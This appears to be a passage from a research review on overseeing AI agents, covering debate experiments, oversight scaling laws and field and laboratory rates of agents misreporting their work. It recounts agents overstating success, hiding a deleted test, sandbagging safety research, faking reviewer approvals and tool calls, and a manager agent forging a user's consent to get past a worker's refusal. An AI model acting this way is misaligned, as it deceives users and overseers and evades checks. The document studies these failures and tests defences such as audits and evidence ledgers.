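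The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that failed, the judge checked less once a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20b, acting as judge, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those made with one. It relied on the critic's objection and summarised it. A manager that asks another worker for a review could make the same mistake and end up trusting two unchecked reports instead of one.

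Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave the full benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. On the programming problems, a second adviser who defended a solution did not provide the same benefit as a critic. Because they tested only five pairings, they present their explanation as a hypothesis. They also used only problems whose answers software can check.

Debate may suit strong judges better than weak ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Strong judges can apparently learn from a conflict between advisers that confuses weak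 judges.

### Wider gaps and chains of overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseer becomes less capable relative to its opponent. Language models played overseer and opponent in four games. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a program that the overseer inspects. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

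Engels and colleagues gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer has rating G in a game and the opponent has rating H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A 400-point Elo disadvantage leaves the overseer with a 9% chance of winning. General ability improved play more in some games than in others. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger attackers wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

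Nested oversight is a proposal for overseeing very capable systems through a chain of models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply, as in Williamson's model of hierarchy.

Suppose the last system is 400 points more capable than the trusted model, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. If the game is even between equally capable players, oversight in a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and a chain of two 200-point steps succeeds 0.24², or 6%, of the time. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps succeed 0.76², or 58%, of the time, and four 100-point steps succeed 52% of the time. A chain therefore helps only if the overseer has an advantage at each step, and even then adding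 too many steps lowers the chance of success.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps for each game, oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates. The estimated success rates fall as the gap widens. The estimates are based on measurements of single steps against opponents instructed to deceive, and they assume that the steps do not affect one another.

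The estimates for this kind of chain don't transfer to layers of agents in a product. The manager at the top of those layers is usually at least as capable as the workers below it, so at each layer it lacks information rather than ability.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate is supposed to work by narrowing a dispute to something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, the first AI traces the calculation, and the dispute comes down to which version of a code library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. The main objection to debate is that a dishonest adviser can build an argument whose flaw is too hard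 to locate.

The dispute cannot narrow in this way if nobody knows where the mistake is. Suppose a dishonest adviser presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still have only a 1% chance of challenging the faulty step. If the opponent challenges a sound step instead, the judge checks it and sides with the dishonest adviser. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments had appeared in debate experiments by 2020, without anyone designing them.

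Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with different rules. One adviser, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. A prover that doesn't know where the mistake is cannot show that any estimate is wrong, and if neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with a similar amount of computation.

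An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument with 100 essential steps is not stable, even if every step is correct. If each step is 99% likely to be correct, the probability that all of them are correct could be anywhere from 0% to 99%, depending on how the errors are related. If the conclusion instead requires only that at least 60 of 100 tests be sound, and each test is 99% likely to be sound, the expected number of unsound tests is one. The probability that more than 40 are unsound is therefore at most 1/41, or about 2.4%, however the errors are related.

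The rules therefore reject true conclusions for which the prover can find no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules cannot distinguish a fragile true argument from a fragile false one. They also assume that human judgement is reliable on the smallest questions and that training leads both advisers to play well. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, which the July 2026 version corrects.

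Stability is hard to achieve in many worker reports. "No test was skipped" is true only if it holds for every line of a log thousands of lines long, so a line-by-line argument for it is as fragile as the argument with 100 essential steps. The test program's own count of the tests it ran would support the same conclusion in one step that the manager can check.

### From judges to managers

In most of these experiments, the adviser was wrong half of the time by design. Workers are usually right, so a manager that trusts them can look better in ordinary use than one that is better at detecting bad advice. For example, a judge who accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice scores 70% in a standard consultancy, while one who believes everything scores 50%. With a worker that is right 95% of the time, the first judge scores 88% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5) and the second scores 95%.

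Scepticism can still be the better policy when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Out of 100 reports, the sceptic accepts 2.5 wrong ones instead of 5 but rejects 9.5 right ones. Scepticism is therefore better if accepting a wrong report does more than 3.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true when accepting a wrong report would mean releasing faulty payment software, but probably not when it would only mean repeating a quick search.

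Rejecting advice is also more useful to a judge than to a manager. When there are only two possible answers, a judge who rejects the adviser's answer is left with the other one. A manager that rejects a report about a company's software still doesn't know what state the software is in, and has to send another worker or check the software itself.

Unlike the judges of the science-fiction stories, however, many managers can inspect the material themselves. They can then get some of the benefit that judges in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study got from reading the article, though those articles fitted into one model's context and the material that a manager delegates may not.

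The advisers had the full text of the story, typically about 7,000 tokens, so an adviser defending the wrong answer could usually have found the right one. Workers on long tasks often lack this advantage. Smyth and colleagues found that workers reviewing hundreds of files often skip some. Even an honest worker may then be unable to answer the manager's questions correctly, and a critic that reads only the worker's report cannot supply what the worker never read.

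## Reports observed in deployed systems

Evidence from ordinary use comes mainly from AI developers, who disclose some of what they see in their own traffic, and from researchers who read logs that programmers have made public. In nearly all of this evidence, the agent is reporting to a person. Coding agents often make claims to users that the agents' own transcripts don't support, though severe cases are uncommon. There is much less evidence on how often a manager agent acts on a worker's false report.

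### What developers have disclosed

The most direct disclosure is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and performance document released with the model in July. Smyth and colleagues quoted its warning that Opus 5 can pass workers' claims on to users unchecked. The warning comes from a review by Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft omitted anything important. Mythos 5 replied that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves as a manager, although internal reports and preliminary measurements had pointed to a problem. Anthropic published the review and called it broadly reasonable.

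The review gives no rate, so readers can't tell how often Opus 5 relays unchecked claims. Mythos 5 could also act as a manager during the review by sending out its own workers, so the warning about unchecked relays may rest partly on those workers' reports.

Less than six weeks after Anthropic said it planned to analyse settings with several agents, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still described its main audit's coverage of such settings as relatively thin. In that audit, an investigator model plays the other agents, which may not reproduce how real managers and workers interact. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but this result doesn't separate reports to users from reports to managers. Anthropic has since replaced both models, as announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

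Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models. In fewer than 0.01% of the Opus 5 completions it monitored, the model gave a seriously misleading account of how it had reached an answer. In one example from an evaluation, Opus 5 calculated $3,300 for a multiple-choice accounting question, but that wasn't among the options. It guessed that the answer key had $3,600 and presented that as the result of its calculation. In its private reasoning, it decided to leave out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch.

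The 0.01% figure covers only cases at least this severe. Staff and outside testers who tried early versions of Opus 5 complained about overconfident claims and made-up data. Mythos 5's review added that the draft understated internal measurements of how often the model made confident claims it later retracted.

OpenAI's disclosures are more about omissions. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests of whether a model mentions obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception in coding tasks and on a broken search tool. These are tests of widely used models, not observations of customers. A Codex worker runs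 on the same model as its manager by default, so a tendency to omit obstacles could affect both the worker's report and the manager's answer to the user.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, also published in November 2026, reports that when OpenAI staff gave GPT-6 Astra safety research, it abandoned solutions that worked and invented obstacles. Somebody who believes in an invented obstacle may give up on an approach that would have succeeded. This is a form of steering in which a person, rather than an agent, is the manager. A false claim that something can't be done is also harder to check than a false claim of success, because there is no finished product to test.

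OpenAI then ran an experiment with matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. These figures measure how much work the models did under test conditions, not how often they misled staff.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI commented that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company did not find the exact cause, and an association with ethical doubts doesn't establish a motive. Still, none of the overclaiming experiments provided evidence this strong that a deployed model may misreport to serve an aim its user doesn't share.

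### What public coding sessions contain

Much of the independent evidence comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that programmers agreed to log between January and April 2026.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined SWE-chat with a second public source to get 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, then a second pass to discard episodes that the conversation didn't support. In 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

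That percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 17.7% of sessions contain one of them. The method misses every false report that the developer didn't notice or worked around without complaining.

Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may not have misreported more often, because the total number of problems per user message fell. The increase was not statistically significant within either group of tools, code editors or command-line agents. A shift toward command-line agents could explain part of the trend, since inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.7% of episodes with those agents and 20.4% with code editors.

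In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the false reports said. They started from the self-reporting problems that Tang and colleagues had found in SWE-chat and kept the cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

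| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent said that a new limit would let the user see all search results, but the search page still requested only 100. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent said that a tool never prints its closing message in a trial run, but the user had a trial run in which it did. |
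| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old version. |

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and had evidence of it. One user asked an agent to resolve the conflicts in a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes awaiting approval. The agent merged the conflicting changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The pull request still showed conflicts, so the user questioned the report.

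The agent tried uploading the work again under the name it expected the pull request to use, but nothing changed. It eventually discovered that it had been uploading to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. It sent the work to the right place and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. A manager that had asked for the test results would have received 225 genuine passes, none of which showed where the work had gone. The user found the mistake by looking at the pull request itself.

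Handling a false report took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. These cases include only problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so uncaught false claims could have a different mix of categories.

To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and compared 435 reports with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and two or more in 100. Their published detection scores imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could resolve were false or unsupported. Some of these errors were minor, such as a wrong count that didn't affect the user's decision. However, the 435 reports include some with unresolved claims, so the true share of reports with a false or unsupported claim could be higher than 37.2%.

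*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, used an AI judge to score about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. It defined "overselling" as making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work. It counted only severe cases, meaning those that were blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% (about four) of 3,627 Transluce sessions. The pooled rate is roughly 1.1%, so the figure of about 2% applies only to the public SWE-chat sessions.

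In one example, an agent was converting a set of tests to work with a new version of a program. When it could not convert one of them, it deleted that test and reported that it had converted the tests. Its reasoning just before the report mentioned the deleted test, so it had not forgotten about it. The release example involved a similar omission.

Zhang also found agents that were supposed to get a review but falsely claimed that the review agent had approved the work. A user who reads only the final answer cannot tell whether the reviewer approved the work, raised an objection or never ran.

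### Incidents between managers and workers

Well-known incidents involving several agents tend to be security breaches. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three. OpenAI agents left each other messages through a hidden channel during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code and coordinated with agents in other test runs. A hacking group had Claude divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking parts for other Claude agents to carry out.

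As Anderson describes them, none of the three incidents involved a manager that believed a worker's false report. In the espionage campaign, misleading information went from the manager to the workers, since each worker saw only a part of the job that looked innocent. A list of prominent incidents is also a poor source of steering cases, because a company whose manager agent approved a faulty release would probably record only a software bug.

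In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent was trying to find out why an app played no sound, and it delegated part of the investigation. The assessment it got back suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The agent then told the user as a fact that this component produced a stream without audio, although none of its observations had isolated that component as the cause.

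The agent replaced the playback code, and the new version built without errors, but a successful build doesn't show why the old version was silent. Later tests that bypassed more of the audio system produced sound, but this still left several possible causes. The worker's assessment had expressed the right amount of doubt, but the manager removed that doubt. Ghafouri and Ferrara saw the same kind of loss when models summarised an article for one another. The worker's report was not false, so a check on its honesty would have found nothing wrong.

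Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's sessions found a case in which a manager agent, Fable 5.1, responded badly to an accurate report from a worker. A user who wanted to publish a review of a proposed code change told Fable only to "post". Fable passed the job to a worker, which refused because it had no direct order from the user. In its reasoning, Fable acknowledged that a message from another agent did not count as consent, but it then started a second worker with a brief written in the user's name. The brief falsely stated that the user had written the review and wanted no further questions. A separate permission check blocked the command.

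The first worker had told its manager exactly which restriction stood in the way, and the manager treated it as an obstacle to get around. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions like this in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model may be slightly more prone than earlier models to distort users' wishes when it briefs workers, but changes in Anthropic's safeguards and instructions could also explain the difference.

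### Why field rates are lower than laboratory rates

The rates below range from under 0.01% to more than 60%, but they measure different things. The second row comes from training rather than deployment, and the last two come from laboratory experiments.

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Seriously misleading account of how the model got an answer | Monitored completions | Under 0.01% |
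| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Final report that clearly contradicts what the model did | Training episodes in environments shared with earlier models | 0.18% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | False self-report that a developer objected to | Public sessions | At most 17.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | Sampled SWE-chat reports | 37.2% |
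| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading account of how much the agent reviewed | Runs of five demanding file reviews | 54.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Hiding that a file would not open | Tasks with a broken file reader | 62.5% |

The measured rate depends heavily on what a study counts. Flagrant deception is rare in deployed systems, but ordinary inaccuracy is not. The Zhang study and the Yang study both used SWE-chat, but one found a rate about 20 times the other's. Most of that gap is probably because one study counted only severe cases and the other counted every unsupported claim. They also drew different samples, and one used an AI judge while the other used the researchers' own annotations.

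Task difficulty also matters, because the experimenters designed their tasks to go wrong or to be demanding. In ordinary use, many tasks succeed and leave the agent with nothing to hide. Suppose that 10% of real tasks run into a problem, agents conceal 60% of those problems, and 30% of the concealments are bad enough to count as severe. The field rate is then

0.10 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.018,

or 1.8%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a laboratory rate of 60% and a field rate of 1.8% could describe the same behaviour.

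The unit of counting has a similar effect. If a completion is one response from the model, a long session may contain hundreds. With 200 completions per session, a problem that occurs in 0.01% of completions could affect up to 2% of sessions. A company that reports problems per completion will therefore publish a much lower rate than one that reports them per session, even if their agents behave identically.

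Some of the remaining difference comes from false reports that nobody detects. Experimenters know which file they removed or which defects they planted, but in a deployed system someone has to find the problem first. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims in their sampled reports, it missed 40% of the claims they had identified. The classifier used to calculate Anthropic's 0.18% rate flags only clear-cut cases, which reduces false alarms but makes the rate a low estimate.

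The SWE-chat sessions also predate the release of Opus 5, while Smyth and colleagues tested Opus 5 and other newer models. Newer models may overclaim less on the same task, but users may also give them longer tasks with more opportunities to skip something. The field data can't separate these effects.

None of these rates can serve as an estimate of how often workers mislead AI managers. Tang and colleagues combined workers' output with the manager's messages before the analysis, and Yang and colleagues left workers' reports to managers for future research. Workers might report more or less carefully to another agent than to a person, and AI managers might notice different errors than people do.

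Users also do much of the correcting in the public sessions. Among the episodes that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% and without an objection in 3.0%. These figures cover problems of every kind, not only false reports, and fewer than a tenth of episodes had a visible resolution. But if agents seldom correct themselves, a manager has to check the work against the report and object when they don't match, as these developers did.

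## Tests of measures that make a manager harder to mislead

A manager can challenge a false report only if it has something to compare the report with. The most direct remedy is to give the manager the evidence, but then it has to do the reading it meant to delegate. So researchers have also tried changing which workers the manager trusts, who is responsible for finding problems, what a report contains and what a worker gains by misreporting.

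### Giving the manager the evidence

In the simulated chain of three agents, Wang and Mannby gave the managers the original text along with the report. This cut the managers' error rate from between 94.7% and 98.0%, depending on the model, to zero in 780 trials. The attacker still fooled the workers as often as before.

That text was one short passage, but in the release example the same remedy would mean giving the manager 200,000 tokens. Wang and Mannby also tried less demanding measures in a real harness, where a worker searched files that included a forgery.

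| Measure | Wrong answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Worker has to quote the original record | 3 |
| Warning that the files may be unreliable | 1 |
| Manager reads the record itself | 0 |

The drop from 15 errors to 3 with quotation and 1 with the warning is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment is too small to show which measure works better. With 40 trials each, the true error rate could be between about 2% and 20% with quotation and between almost zero and 13% with the warning. If the true rates were 7.5% and 2.5%, an experiment would need roughly 300 trials of each measure to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

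The warning adds only a sentence to the instructions. However, every trial in this comparison included a forgery, so the results don't measure how often a warned system would reject a genuine record. If one task in 100 involved a forgery and the warning led the system to reject 2% of genuine records, then over 100 tasks it would prevent about 0.35 errors and cause about 2. A warning therefore makes more sense for files that outsiders can edit than for a company's own test logs.

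Quotation worked well partly because each question could be answered from a single record. In the release example, an accurate quotation of the log's last line would still mislead the manager, so the manager would have to choose which line to ask for.

Giving a manager the evidence can remove errors that the worker adds, but not errors that the manager would make alone, such as misjudging the forgery that had no visible flaws.

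### Changing which workers the manager trusts

In the TrustFork benchmark, workers' labels influenced which workers the manager consulted and trusted. Mao and colleagues tested three defences with Minimax-M3 as the manager: hiding the labels, certifying that the labels were genuine, and forcing a check before any agent changed the files.

Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures in each of three harnesses). The manager missed fewer risks (that score fell by 6 to 9 points out of 100) and more often reassigned work after new evidence came in. But the harm left at the end of the runs fell in only one harness. The table gives the harm score, where lower is better, and the average time per task in seconds.

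| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels certified | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 (153 s) | 18.1 (270 s) | 24.1 (266 s) | 17.3 (341 s) |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 (285 s) | 14.4 (287 s) | 16.9 (269 s) | 17.7 (370 s) |
| Pi | 20.6 (132 s) | 22.1 (160 s) | 23.4 (139 s) | 21.6 (187 s) |

Differences of a point or so may be noise, especially because a language model assigned the scores. Certifying the labels produced the larger increases in harm. Mao and colleagues suggest that certification gives a label more influence by making it more credible, although certification doesn't rule out tampering.

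The manager did slightly better on the users' tasks in this test when the labels were hidden, although hiding them could make it harder for a manager to give difficult jobs to strong models.

Forcing the manager to make a check lowered the score for missed risks from 24.9 to 13.4 in the OpenCode harness and from 23.1 to 15.2 in Pi, but raised it from 25.7 to 32.0 in OpenClaw. The manager in OpenClaw did finish more of its checks in time, but it probably had little to check against because OpenClaw delivered safer responses far less often than the other two harnesses. A check based on incomplete reports may even have made the manager more confident in bad advice.

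Runs without any added defence show a similar pattern. An independent check preceded the action in 46.8% of tasks in OpenCode, 37.0% in Pi and 19.0% in OpenClaw, and risk carried through to the final state in 26.4%, 29.4% and 34.1% respectively. Within OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 checked first in 62.7% of tasks and let risk through in 10.2%, while Minimax-M2.5 checked first in 7.5% and let risk through in 56.8%. The two models surely differ in other ways, so checking can't explain the whole difference. Still, a designer who wants to require checks should first make sure the harness delivers every worker's report.

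### Making one worker responsible

A team can fail without any false reports if nobody looks for the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided a programming job into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and spent no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.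 A program within the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up. In the other job, the program had to recommend 50 news articles with many views but almost no misinformation, and these goals also conflicted.

The table shows how many percentage points of safety the team lost compared with a single agent, and how many it gained from the most reliable remedy, a safety lead with a written specification. Safety means the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

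| Model | Sepsis: lost by team | Sepsis: gained from remedy | News: lost by team | News: gained from remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 84.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 29.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 10.4 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest drop in safety on one job and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable the model is or how safely it works alone.

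Several obvious remedies did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager approve every part before a coder could finish it, had coders review one another, and added a separate reviewer for each coder. They also tried all three kinds of review with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models with the sepsis job, most of all Mythos Preview, but not others.

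Requiring coders to escalate safety concerns to the manager also failed. One likely reason is that coders can only escalate problems that somebody has found, and in ordinary teams an agent observed harmful results in only about 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of news runs.

In the remedy shown in the table, the manager wrote a safety specification for all eight coders before dividing the work, and made one of them the safety lead. The lead had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. Appointing a lead without writing the specification was less reliable. On the sepsis job, it added 79 points for Mythos Preview but nothing for Opus 4.1.

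Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it seems to be somebody else's job. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. Single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average, but only 3.9 points higher after the researchers allowed for these three behaviours. The safety lead's advantage over an ordinary team also shrank, from 26.4 points to 6.4. The advantage of the written specification barely changed, from 15.2 points to 14.4, seemingly because the specification makes each coder more cautious rather than getting anyone to test the whole program.

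This evidence is weaker for the news job, where the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, a share that could be due to chance. Even in the sepsis job, the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so something else could have caused both the testing and the better scores. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's result, which could have influenced what it looked for, even though it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

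The remedy has drawbacks. The goals conflicted, so teams that caught more sepsis cases generally spent more. A safety lead that can change any file is also dangerous if compromised. All the agents in this experiment were cooperative, whereas in TrustFork the harm often came through a worker with power over the files. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead that could block a release but not edit the code. They found a similar benefit from an independent ethics lead when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals. All their models were from Anthropic's Claude family.

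### Changing what a report contains

A report is easier to check when it links each claim to its evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that builds these links from the record of an agent's session instead of asking the agent to describe its own work. The software copies every message, command and result, and a language model then groups these records and connects them with links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reader can start from a claim in the final answer and follow the links to the command output or changed file behind it.

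In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a code library, and its first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but the links showed which test covered which behaviour.

Kim and colleagues present two demonstrations of this kind but don't measure whether readers catch more errors. Because the model that adds the links can get them wrong, the researchers keep the original records visible.

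*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea. The researchers' software builds a graph of an agent's behaviour using fixed rules, without a language model. A monitor model then receives the graph and looks for decisions a user should check. In one test, the researchers had changed five behaviours of a program in ways its existing tests did not detect. Across eight monitor models, the graph improved results in most settings.

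The researchers also tested the monitor on real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only what came before the objection. With the graph, seven of the eight models got better at identifying the decision the user objected to, by 1 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Even the best model scored only 52, so a manager with such a monitor would still miss many of these decisions.

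An evidence ledger can also produce many false alarms. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested an agent that compared 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections with packets of evidence. The agent classified 67.6% correctly, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that were contradicted, were unsupported or had mixed evidence (88.5%), but also 295 of the 900 supported ones (32.8%).

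Most claims in that test were bad, which makes false alarms look like less of a problem than they would be in practice. Yang and colleagues' study of coding reports suggests that about a fifth of workers' claims are false or unsupported, which would mean 200 bad claims in every 1,000. At the same rates as in the test, the ledger would flag 177 of those and 262 good ones, so only 40% of the flagged claims would be bad. The manager would have to look into 439 claims instead of 1,000, and would miss 23 bad ones.

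A ledger is only as reliable as the records behind it. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim about an agent can be checked only if someone has first specified the policy, the scope, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes those records. Agents often record their own approvals. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit cannot show that nothing is missing. The harness should write the record instead, because a worker could omit the same fact from both its report and its log.

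Lumbroso would have workers state what would have changed each important choice, which a link to evidence does not show. A full record has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the degree of confidence and the "falsifier", meaning the evidence that would reverse the recommendation. In the release example, the worker might write that it recommends release because all tests passed, but would recommend waiting if any payment test had not run. The manager can then check the log for payment tests that did not run. Lumbroso also describes a convention that every report of finished work should list what the agent did not verify.

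A worker can invent a condition that would change its choice as easily as it can invent a reason for it, so Lumbroso proposes a two-step test. A reader who took no part in the work sees only the record and predicts whether a specific change to the task would alter the choice. The worker's model then does the task afresh with and without that change, and the evaluator compares the results with the prediction. For example, if a worker says that missing payment tests would change its recommendation, but it recommends the same thing without them, that condition may not have influenced its choice. A wrong prediction could also come from missing context or from a model that varies from run to run.

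Nobody has yet published results from this test. Of the report formats described here, only the graph by Sun and colleagues and the ledger by Chen and colleagues have measured results, and neither experiment involved a manager making decisions based on workers' reports.

### Auditing a share of the reports

A manager that can't check every report can check some at random. The share it needs to check depends on what a worker gains by misreporting. Suppose that a worker gains g from a false report that nobody detects and nothing from an honest report of failure. The manager audits a share a of reports, and an audit detects a false report with probability d. A worker that is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty L. The expected value of a false report is

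(1 − ad)g − adL.

Misreporting stops paying when this is zero or less, which gives

a ≥ g / (d(g + L)).

If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 9, the manager has to audit 10% of reports when audits catch every falsehood and 20% when they catch half. An auditor that missed 40% of false claims, as GPT-6 Astra did with the coding reports, would have to check about 17%.

In the release example, checking all five workers would add 200,000 tokens of reading per task if the auditor read everything they read. Auditing only 10% of the reports would reduce that to an average of 20,000 tokens.

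Without a penalty, the manager has to audit every report with perfect detection to make the worker indifferent. With a penalty of 9 and a gain of 1, audits that detect less than 10% of falsehoods can't deter the worker even if they cover every report. False alarms also raise the required audit rate, because audits may penalise an honest worker too. If audits wrongly penalise a share f of the honest reports they check, the minimum rate becomes g / (d(g + L) − fL). With the same penalty and gain and 50% detection, a 10% false-alarm rate raises the required audit rate from 20% to about 24%.

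It is less clear what a penalty means for an AI. During training it can be a lower score, and developers can easily make the penalty for a detected falsehood nine times the reward for an undetected one. The audit rate then affects which habits the model learns. But training against an auditor can also teach a model to hide its behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers penalised models when a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. This amounts to lowering d, so developers need a higher audit rate.

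Models may also tamper with the records, so an audit can't rely on a transcript that the worker can alter. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

After training, a manager has few ways to deter a worker from misleading it. It can discard the report, repeat the job with another model or withdraw the worker's permissions, but a worker that exists for one task has nothing obvious to lose. A company could track which models fail audits and give them less work, which would pressure the models' developers but not the worker writing the current report.

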